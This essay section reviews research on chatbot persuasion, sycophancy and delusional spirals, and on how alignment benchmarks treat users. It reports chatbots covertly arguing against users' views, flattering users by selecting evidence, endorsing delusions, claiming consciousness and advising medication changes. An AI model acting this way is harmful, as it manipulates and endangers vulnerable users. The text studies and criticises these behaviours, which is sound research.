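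### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose a topic and pay people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot service with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, so this evidence is much newer than the studies of GPT-4o.

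For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

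| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert arguments had few chances to influence users. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the covert group, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the service. Even then, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject.

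But lack of opportunity isn't the whole explanation. If the entire effect came from the 60% who encountered it, their average shift would be about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is presumably less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect straight afterwards and some of it may have faded later. In an earlier test on the same service, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The effect on people's opinions was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

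The open conversation moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' much smaller experiment barely moved, but half a point is roughly the upper end of that experiment's interval, so the two results may not conflict. Their control group had also read an opposing argument, which could have moved some people by itself. Opinions on basic income may also be easier to change. Velez and colleagues chose the topic partly because many Americans have no settled opinion on it.

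These results matter for the constitutive claim, which is stronger if people's wants change as they talk to a model. The open conversation shows that a chatbot can quickly change what people favour. The eight weeks of covert argument suggest that people's views on a subject may change very little if they seldom discuss it with the chatbot. But many people talk to chatbots about their health, work or relationships every day, so a chatbot with a bias on those subjects would have many more opportunities to influence them. Support for a basic income policy is also not a close measure of what people want for their own lives.

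### Does shared wording lead to shared opinion?

Even if shared words lead to a shared picture of a situation, as Pickering and Garrod argue, people can still disagree about it. Shared wording is more likely to affect opinions through trust. If people trust a chatbot that talks like them, they may accept more of what it tells them.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that wording and agreement reinforce each other in some people who develop delusions while using chatbots. In their account, a chatbot mirrors the user's words and grammar, elaborates on the user's personal ideas, and validates those ideas without testing them against reality. They call the combined effect an "amplification spiral", but treat mirroring and validation as separate mechanisms. They note that researchers still have to study whether more mirroring makes delusions more likely.

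If wording does have an unusual effect, it probably comes from the chatbot copying the user, since only the chatbot copied more than people copy each other in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*. The paper suggests that once a chatbot writes coherently enough, people adapt to it as they would to another person, largely unconsciously.

The most direct test of whether matching a user's language changes the user's opinion appears to be Buckley McMahon's bachelor's thesis, *Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (2026). Twenty people each held six short debates with GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as whether everyone should receive participation awards. The chatbot always took the opposing side. Its instructions told it to match the person's language in three of the debates and to avoid it in the other three. The instructions worked, since the matching version repeated about twice as much of people's wording.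 People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each debate.

On average, people moved 5.7 points toward the matching chatbot and 7.2 points toward the mismatched one, a difference that was far from statistically significant. They found the matching chatbot's arguments easier to understand and trusted it slightly more, though the difference in trust was not significant either. Five people moved, on average, away from the mismatched chatbot's position, compared with one for the matching chatbot.

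With 20 participants, the thesis could have detected only a large effect. The two versions also differed in more than wording. To keep its language unlike the participant's, the mismatched chatbot could adopt the persona of an analyst or a policy adviser, which may have made it sound more expert. Buckley McMahon adds that having to reuse people's words may have left the matching chatbot less room to make a good argument. These differences could have hidden a real benefit of matching.

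Sarma and Rajan, in *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, also found that users' expressed opinions shifted in a set of about 1.8 million chat exchanges, although users hardly imitated the AI's vocabulary. But the study estimated opinions from the text of users' messages, and a user who moves from one question to another can write very different messages without having changed their mind.

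A better experiment would fix the arguments in advance, then express them either in the user's own vocabulary or in equally simple words that the user hadn't used. Some participants would get arguments for their existing view and others arguments against it. If matched wording made both sets of arguments more persuasive, it would be a general aid to persuasion, as useful to a chatbot that corrects people as to one that flatters them. If it strengthened only the arguments for people's existing views, the result would be much closer to the spiral that Augustin and colleagues describe.

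## Belief feedback loops in simulations and chat logs

The spiral that Augustin and colleagues describe ends in delusion, a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. In one case from 2025, an accountant with no history of mental illness began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

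The mutual-amplification account of such cases is that a user brings up a strange idea, the chatbot endorses it, the user becomes more convinced and says so, and the chatbot goes further. The rival account is that the person was becoming ill anyway and the chatbot only supplied material for the delusion. Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional to find out which is right, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and chat logs that people donated afterwards.

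### A rational user and a sycophantic bot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a chatbot could lead someone into a false belief even if that person reasoned perfectly. Their simulated user is considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and at first thinks both equally likely. In the simulated world, vaccines are safe. A conversation lasts 100 rounds, each with four steps:

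1. The user states a view, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up.
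4. The user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The unsuspecting user assumes that every reply is impartial. A headline unfavourable to vaccines has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Each unfavourable report therefore multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each favourable report divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If she starts from even odds, eleven more unfavourable reports than favourable ones bring her to about 86 to 1, or 98.9% confidence, and twelve more bring her to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues set the threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral at 99%, a level at which someone might act on the false belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

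An impartial bot will rarely produce twelve net unfavourable reports, because the evidence favours the truth. With a sycophantic bot, the next report depends on what the user already believes. Let *s* be the share of replies that are sycophantic and *f* the user's current confidence in the false view. Then:

*P*(next report favours the false view) = (1 − *s*) × 0.4 + *s* × *f*

With *s* at 0.8, an undecided user has a 48% chance of getting an unfavourable report. If she gets one, her confidence in the false view rises to 60%, and the chance that the next report is also unfavourable rises to 56%. At 90% confidence in the false view, that chance is 80%. The same loop can reinforce the truth, since a user who is 90% sure that vaccines are safe has only a 16% chance of getting an unfavourable report. Some simulated users therefore soon became certain of the truth and others of the falsehood,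 although the bot had no aim of convincing them of either.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each rate of sycophancy. Hardly any users spiralled with an impartial bot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Fully sycophantic replies contain no information about the world, so a user is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. Even a 10% rate of sycophancy produced significantly more spirals than none. A comparison bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, also misled some users, but significantly fewer at every rate, so sycophancy did harm beyond that of false statements alone.

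### Truthful bots and suspicious users

Two obvious remedies are to stop the bot from making things up and to warn users that it may be flattering them. Chandra and colleagues tested each separately and then both together.

| | Unsuspecting user | User who suspects sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that can invent evidence | Spirals rise from almost none to 50% of conversations | Far fewer spirals; significantly above the impartial bot at sycophancy rates of 10–50%, with a decline from 60% |
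| Bot limited to true statements | Fewer spirals, but still significantly above the impartial bot from a 10% rate | Few spirals, but significantly above the impartial bot from a 20% rate |

The truthful bot can still mislead people because it chooses which truths to report. Suppose it is always sycophantic. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the bot can find a supporting headline unless both headlines favour safety, so it succeeds 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she says they are safe, it reports an unfavourable headline only when both are unfavourable, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). An undecided user therefore gets an unfavourable report 40% of the time, the same as with an impartial bot. Unfavourable reports become more likely than favourable ones only when she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous. Starting from even odds, she would need three more unfavourable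 reports than favourable ones to become that sure, and truthfulness helps because most users never have such an unlucky start.

The suspicious user starts out not knowing how sycophantic the bot is and tries to work it out from the replies. If the bot nearly always agrees with her, she notices and discounts what it reports, so she stays unsure about vaccines. Moderate sycophancy is harder to detect. The truthful bot misled suspicious users more than the one that could invent evidence, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot only selects which truths to report. Among real users, the accountant and a man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but they continued to spiral.

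### What a simulation can establish

The simulation shows that, under the stated assumptions, sycophancy is enough to produce confident false beliefs, even in someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning. This counters the view that only careless or gullible users could be at risk. It doesn't show how many real cases arise this way. The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult, never loses interest, and treats 100 replies as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

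Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This seems too strong, since a real person can resist by checking elsewhere or closing the app. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together after using an ordinary sycophantic chatbot, though we would have expected them to move apart based on the simulation. But that chatbot also gave people useful facts, and people discussed each decision with it only briefly.

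One step in the simulation has better experimental support, the one in which the user takes evidence chosen to please her as independent confirmation. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule that the sequence 2-4-6 fits. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is a narrower one, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

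When the sequences came from a prepared list of random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences in its ordinary way, only 5.9% did, about the same as when the researchers instructed it to confirm people's guesses (8.4%). In both cases, people also grew more confident. When the researchers told it to praise participants but gave no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, much as in the simulation, where the bot flatters the user purely by selecting evidence. Still, people have little reason to resist being wrong about a number puzzle, and three rounds are very different from weeks of conversation about the nature of reality.

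### Four paths of influence in chat logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for feedback loops in the real conversations of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Many of these people had worked out grand pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot's encouragement, or believed that it was sentient. Their logs contain 390,447 messages. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

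The researchers then estimated how far earlier delusional messages predicted later ones along four paths: from person to chatbot, from chatbot to person, from the person to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. Their model keeps a running total for each path. Every delusional message adds one to the total, and the total shrinks by a fixed proportion each time the speaker at the receiving end takes a turn:

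new total = (old total + new delusional messages) × *e*^(−λ)

Influence fades faster when λ is larger, with a half-life of 0.693/λ turns. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the total builds up. To predict the next message, the model multiplies this total by β, the strength of the path, and adds the result to the log-odds that the message will endorse a delusion.

| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds for the next turn | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
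|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| Person to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. Along the path from person to chatbot, λ is 1.51, so one delusional message adds 5.68 × *e*^(−1.51) = 1.25 to the log-odds for the chatbot's next reply, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. One reply later, the same message multiplies them by only about 1.3. The strength of 5.68 therefore makes the person's influence look more dominant than it is, because most of it has faded before the first reply. The chatbot's influence on the person starts weaker but lasts longer.

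Mehta and colleagues compared this model with a one-way version in which the chatbot echoes the person but does not influence them. The two-way model fitted much better, with a likelihood ratio statistic of 2988.49. This statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models assign to the data. The two-way model has three extra parameters: the average strength of the chatbot's influence on the person, how much that strength varies between people, and how fast the influence fades. If the chatbot had no influence, a statistic above about 8 would be unusual.

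So what the chatbot wrote helped to predict what the person wrote next, even after accounting for all the delusional content the person had already written. The 1.7 in the table is a better guide to the size of the influence than the huge test statistic, because with about 181,000 user messages the test could have detected even a faint effect.

### Why prediction isn't proof of influence

A factor outside the model could also have produced this pattern. If a user's illness gets worse over a sleepless night, or the conversation turns to a subject that brings out the delusion, the chatbot's messages may become more delusional shortly before the user's do, without causing the change in the user's messages. The comparison is evidence against one particular one-way model, not against every account in which the chatbot is harmless. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that dependence over time is necessary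 but not sufficient for causation.

The labels add further uncertainty. About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled delusional were not delusional according to most of the three human raters, and the model missed about a fifth of the messages that most raters considered delusional. Its input for each message also included the three preceding messages. If a delusional chatbot reply made the model more likely to label an ambiguous user answer delusional, the labelling would have created some of the influence that the researchers measured.

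The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) are also an unusual group. They all felt a chatbot had harmed them, and many came from a support group and some through journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. That makes sense for studying how delusional conversations unfold, but it means the logs can't show how often a chatbot endorses a strange idea and the user doesn't take it seriously. Ten of the 19 mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and one mostly used GPT-5. The model is unknown for the other eight.

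### The chatbot's influence on itself

Defenders of the relational view can point out that mutual influence fits the logs better than one-way influence. But the largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, which defenders of the model-level view can cite. On average, this influence nearly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, and for a quarter of the chatbot's messages it raised them more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. In these conversations, chatbots' agreement with their own earlier messages may have been a bigger problem than their agreement with users, which public discussion usually blames.

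Defenders of the relational view can reply that this influence passes through the conversation. The chatbot's earlier messages affect it only because they are in its context, which the user helped to write. Mehta and colleagues' model resets every total to zero when a new conversation starts. Part of the accumulated influence also reflects how often the chatbots wrote something delusional, which they did partly in response to users.

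Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conversation history by giving the same history to different models. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues did this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), using a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. GPT-5 had written the chatbot's side, adopting a name and claiming to be conscious. Five other models received all of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or none of it, as if they had written the chatbot's messages themselves. They then replied to messages from Lee, such as one about stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3.

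GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 without the history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but with the whole history it described itself as a mind that had emerged from its conversations with Lee. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer as the history grew, and sometimes took responsibility for the earlier messages while steering Lee away from the delusion.

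This is strong evidence for the model-level view of the flywheel. If the same words draw one model further into a delusion and lead another to intervene, the difference must come from the models. Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to most prompts, and Lee was fictional, but the gap between the two groups of models was large.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion by replaying real conversations. It took passages from 18 of the people in the same collection of logs and had several models answer each user message, given the original conversation up to that point. Another language model judged that 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o answered again and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The original replies are a poor baseline because the researchers deliberately chose passages where the behaviour occurred.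 The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer comparison, and it suggests that developers can remove much of the problem. Newer models are not always better, however, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1%.

The same study also gives the relational side some support. Adding another 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues controlled for how much of it the chatbot had already shown. A long shared history therefore seems to do more than make a model repeat its earlier behaviour. The product around the model may matter too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did but was still sycophantic. It also found that results differed between the chat interface and the API.

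None of this requires the constitutive claim. Chandra and colleagues specify separate rules for how the bot chooses evidence and how the user updates her beliefs, and Mehta and colleagues fit one equation to the person's messages and another to the chatbot's. Both models therefore meet Schönherr's standard.

### Simulated users with a history of unusual beliefs

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) simulated chatbot users from real people's Reddit posts. They started with 1,166 Reddit users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. For comparison, they matched these users on general language and activity with people who posted about subjects such as engineering or cooking. A small language model then imitated each person from five of their old posts and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, Llama-8B or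 Qwen-8B.

A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations with simulated users from the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 a turn with all three chatbots. In the comparison group it fell by a little over 0.01. The score rose fastest when the topic was whether reality is real, which the chatbots tended to answer with remarks about philosophers' simulation theories.

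The comparison between groups isn't good evidence that the chatbots caused the rise. The two groups differ in the trait being studied, and a language model imitating a paranoid person might drift toward caricature whoever it was talking to. There was no comparison group of simulated users who kept writing without a chatbot, so we don't know how much drift to expect without one. The classifier also learned from labels based on which forum each post came from, so it may partly detect subject matter rather than belief. For example, someone who describes a frightening feeling of unreality may still know that the world is real.

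A second comparison is more informative because it kept the simulated users the same and changed the chatbot. When Shimgekar and colleagues gave the chatbots the current score before each reply, the scores fell by nearly 0.02 a turn instead of rising. The chatbots stopped elaborating on strange premises and became more cautious. So the chatbots' replies affected where the conversation went, though some of the fall may reflect only their more careful wording. The study shows how two language models influence each other. No person's beliefs were at stake, and Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims.

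### Would the delusions have developed anyway?

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new inventions into their delusions. A man who thinks the television is sending him messages would probably have been ill without a television. On the rival account, the same goes for a man who thinks he has awakened a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson don't go that far, since they also explain how sycophancy could reinforce psychotic thinking.

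Some cases must be coincidence. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would be ill in any given week whatever the chatbot did. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues add in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) that dramatic cases are the ones that reach journalists and medical journals, and that nobody has good figures on people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. They still think chatbots differ importantly from television, because a television doesn't adapt its programmes to what the viewer has just said.

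Medical histories don't settle the matter. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, 102 of which involved delusions. Only 5.9% of all the reports mentioned earlier psychosis, and 32.4% mentioned any earlier mental illness. If those figures are accurate, most cases were not relapses of a known psychotic illness. But some could have been first episodes, and some reports came from other people who may not have known the person's history. The reports also give only limited support to the mutual-amplification account, since 31.9% described the chatbot as validating the person's beliefs, though it may have done so in other cases without anyone mentioning it.

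Augustin and colleagues describe in their review a published case that looks a little like an experiment. A patient with no earlier psychosis recovered, then relapsed after returning to the chatbot. But the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse by itself.

The two accounts can each be right about different people. Augustin and colleagues borrow a distinction between a chatbot that acts as an "amplifier" of an existing illness and a "catalyst" for symptoms in someone previously healthy. Even when a chatbot is an amplifier, its replies could determine whether a passing suspicion becomes a conviction that ruins someone's life, so the person's existing vulnerability doesn't mean the outcome would have been the same without the chatbot.

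Changes to the models could help distinguish the accounts. If chatbots only supply the subject matter, a more sycophantic version should change what people are deluded about but not how many become deluded. Nicholls and colleagues observe that reports of delusions linked to GPT-4o were rare until about a year after its release, by which time updates had made it more sycophantic. The timing fits mutual amplification, but press attention was also growing and could have increased reports. A study that followed a large group of users through such a change, including those who never came to harm, could show whether delusions increased or only reports of them.

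## What this means for how alignment is evaluated

Researchers mostly evaluate alignment with benchmarks, which typically give every model the same questions or tasks and score the responses in a fixed way. This makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out the scaffold and the user, both of which can matter a great deal.

### What benchmarks score

Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks to find out how much of an interaction they take into account. Two coders read each benchmark's documentation and rated the benchmark on eight dimensions of interaction, from 0 (ignored) to 2 (explicitly measured).

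| What a benchmark could score | Benchmarks rated 2 |
|---|---|
| Handling of incomplete requests | Rifts |
| The user's control over how the model does the task | None (τ-bench got a 1) |
| Help for the user in checking the answer | None (all got a 0) |
| Use of earlier turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Building and repairing common ground | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Who does the work of repair | Common Ground |
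| Adapting to the individual user | CURATe |
| Realistic rules and oversight | τ-bench |

CURATe tests whether a model remembers a safety-critical fact about the user later in the conversation, just as Anna's chatbot would have to remember her warfarin. In τ-bench, an agent handles a customer's order or booking under a company's rules. Common Ground is a puzzle that two partners solve together. MT-Bench follows each question with a second one that builds on it.

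None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether a reply helps the user check it, for instance by stating what the model has assumed or how sure it is. That total slightly overstates the gap, because it includes JudgeBench, which tests AI judges, and exam-style tests such as MMLU-Pro, which nobody would expect to measure this. The four benchmarks designed around interaction (CURATe, Rifts, τ-bench and Common Ground) omit it too, which is stronger evidence of a gap. But the audit's eight dimensions come from research that already emphasises interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a different set would have produced a different audit.

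Using messages from real people doesn't solve the problem. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations, but it scores only the model's final reply, so it got a 0 on six of the eight dimensions.

A benchmark that filled the gap would need to test people as well as replies. A note about the model's confidence could reassure people without helping them find a mistake, as clarifying questions seem to have done in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. A better test would give people some faulty answers and count how many of the faults they catch.

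### Four scaffolds and no users

A test of 180 transcripts by Vishwarupe and colleagues shows what such benchmarks miss. Three models each answered 15 prompts on medical, legal and technical matters under four different system prompts. One was an ordinary chatbot prompt. The other three told the model to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to help the user check the answer. The table gives the average scores for help with checking, on a scale from 0 to 2, for the 12 prompts that left something out.

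| | Ordinary | Ask first | Plan and confirm | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The paper describes no participants or simulated users. The prompts were fixed, and within each model only the system prompt changed. The test therefore measures how models respond to scaffolds, not how different people would fare with them. Vishwarupe and colleagues leave a study with participants as the next step.

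It still gives good reason to test the configuration people will actually use. Suppose a company tried the three models with the ordinary prompt, chose Llama because it scored highest, and then added the instruction to help with checking. Llama would then score 0.50, while Claude would have scored 2.00 with the same instruction. Llama's drop could be chance, since its differences across scaffolds were not statistically significant, but Claude's rise was far too large to be chance.

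The same table also supports the model-level view. All three models received the same instruction and questions, so responsiveness to a scaffold is a trait of the model, and a developer could try to increase it through training.

GPT-4o's flat score may make it look less responsive than it is. The paper illustrates the scaffolds with a GPT-4o conversation about blood pressure medicine in which the same instruction works well, with a score of 2. Each average comes from only twelve transcripts. GPT-4o is also much older than Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's current models would respond.

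### Scoring one reply for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared safety ratings of the same AI replies with and without information about the user. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask. Professionals in both fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients who were more or less vulnerable to bad advice. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, a chronic illness and few people to turn to. An AI judge rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile.

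When the judge had the profile, the average for highly vulnerable users fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed at about 5 or rose slightly. For moderately vulnerable users, it fell by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice.

The same advice was riskier for vulnerable people to follow. The models weren't giving them worse advice, since the judge rated identical replies both times. A judge who doesn't know that Ben takes warfarin would probably rate his chatbot's answer as safe.

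Real users may mention their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the ones that chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists shared on average 4.5 of the top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. However, people may not type the facts they say they would mention.

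The size of the drop is uncertain, because nobody checked the AI judge's ratings against those of experts. A judge that has read about someone's debts and illnesses might mark down any advice. Researchers could test this by having it rate advice that a good professional had written for that person. If this also scored 3, the judge would be too harsh.

Someone who holds the model-level view can adopt this method without abandoning that view. They would score a model's replies against many profiles and report the lowest group average alongside the overall average. The stricter version of the view requires that an aligned model never serve any of its likely users very badly, so the lowest average is the relevant measure there.

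### Crossing models with users

Profiles show how one reply suits different people, but real users also write different messages and get different replies. To separate the effects of the model from those of the user, an evaluator can use a crossed design, in which each kind of user tries each model. The table shows two invented results, with scores out of 100 for how well the models served the users.

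| | Novices | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First result:** model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| **Second result:** model A | 80 | 75 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |

The evaluator can then calculate how far the effect of the user depends on the model:

interaction = (A with novices − A with experts) − (B with novices − B with experts)

In the first result this is 20 − (−20) = 40. The models have the same average, and so do the two groups of users, so all the variation comes from how models and users combine. A benchmark that gave both models a 70 would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Someone who believes the evidential claim should hope for this kind of result, because no single score for a model would predict how it serves a particular user.

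In the second result the interaction is 5 − 5 = 0. Model A is 20 points better for both novices and experts, and novices do 5 points better than experts with either model. An evaluator could test only novices or only experts and still get the ranking of the models and the gap between them right. Describing alignment as a property of the model leaves out only the small difference that the user makes.

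Neither result settles the constitutive claim. Even in the first, "serves novices well and experts badly" describes model A, which may explain every step at more length than experts want.

An interaction also doesn't always make an overall ranking misleading. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a chatbot that asked about other medicines raised Ben's chance of a warning by about 73 percentage points and didn't change Anna's. This interaction is large, but the chatbot that asks is at least as good for each of them. An overall ranking is misleading only when the order reverses, as it did for Llama and Claude when the scaffold changed.

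Evidence that bears more directly on the constitutive claim would have to concern particular pairs of person and model. Suppose the same people used both models many times for similar tasks. If some did consistently better with one model than we would expect from their own record and from that model's record with similar people, that would be an effect of the pair. Jones and colleagues couldn't look for such an effect in their tangram games, because each student had only one partner. Even a clear effect might be due to an unmeasured trait of the person, and Schönherr would want to rule that out first.

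### Conversations with simulated users

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, found that most evaluations tested the model by itself and few studied people interacting with it. Evaluations with several turns are now common, and they can reveal differences that don't show in a single reply. Ding and Tan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction*, illustrate this with a beginner who asks why some code plays no sound. Two models correctly suggest that a variable's name doesn't match. When the beginner doesn't understand how to fix it, one model repeats the principle, while the other explains which line to find and which two names to compare. Someone who scored only the first replies might rate the models equally.

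In many of these evaluations, a language model plays the user because using human participants is slow and expensive. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a recent example with conversations of up to six turns. Five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated how realistically six models played a user. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for every model under test. Using the same simulated user makes the comparison fair in a sense, but it can't show whether the ranking would change with a different sort of user.

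Simulated users also differ from real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had simulated users attempt the tasks from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2, when told to play a particular kind of person, wrote 2,102. Simulated users also tended to give more positive feedback and reveal more about themselves, so a simulated Ben would probably mention his warfarin. Liu and colleagues conclude that evaluations with simulated users could be too optimistic, though they didn't measure whether the chatbots scored higher in them.

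Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how much an agent's success depends on who plays the customer, using the retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. When they changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had real people attempt 18 of the tasks. With Americans, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with one.

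Part of that second difference may be an artefact of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times, and a task can fail all five through bad luck, so we'd expect some successes on another try even with the same simulated customer. Luck doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39% so easily, because it should pull results toward the 18-task average of 50%.

The agent also did worse with some real people than with others, which a test with a single simulated customer would not have shown. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

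*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the evaluation closest to a crossed design. It tested 13 combinations of a model playing the user and a model playing the assistant, and measured the share of the user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" That share ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% depending on which played the assistant.

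These results don't show that users matter far more than assistants, because the researchers measured the user's own messages, which the user was bound to influence more. The difference between 17.8% and 52.9% is also between simulators, not between kinds of people. When the researchers described the user as anxious about relationships, the share rose by 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 playing the user but only 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. Yan and colleagues also cite a study that made the same comparison with simulated and real users and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to real users than to simulated ones.

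*PRISM-X* (2026) found that most measured traits of people's conversational behaviour did not vary significantly with the model they were talking to. How much they revealed about themselves did vary, but only slightly. People's behaviour changed much more with the subject of the conversation. If this holds generally, an evaluator could study how a group of people behave with one model and reuse much of that description for the next. These are averages, though, and some individuals may have behaved quite differently with different models.

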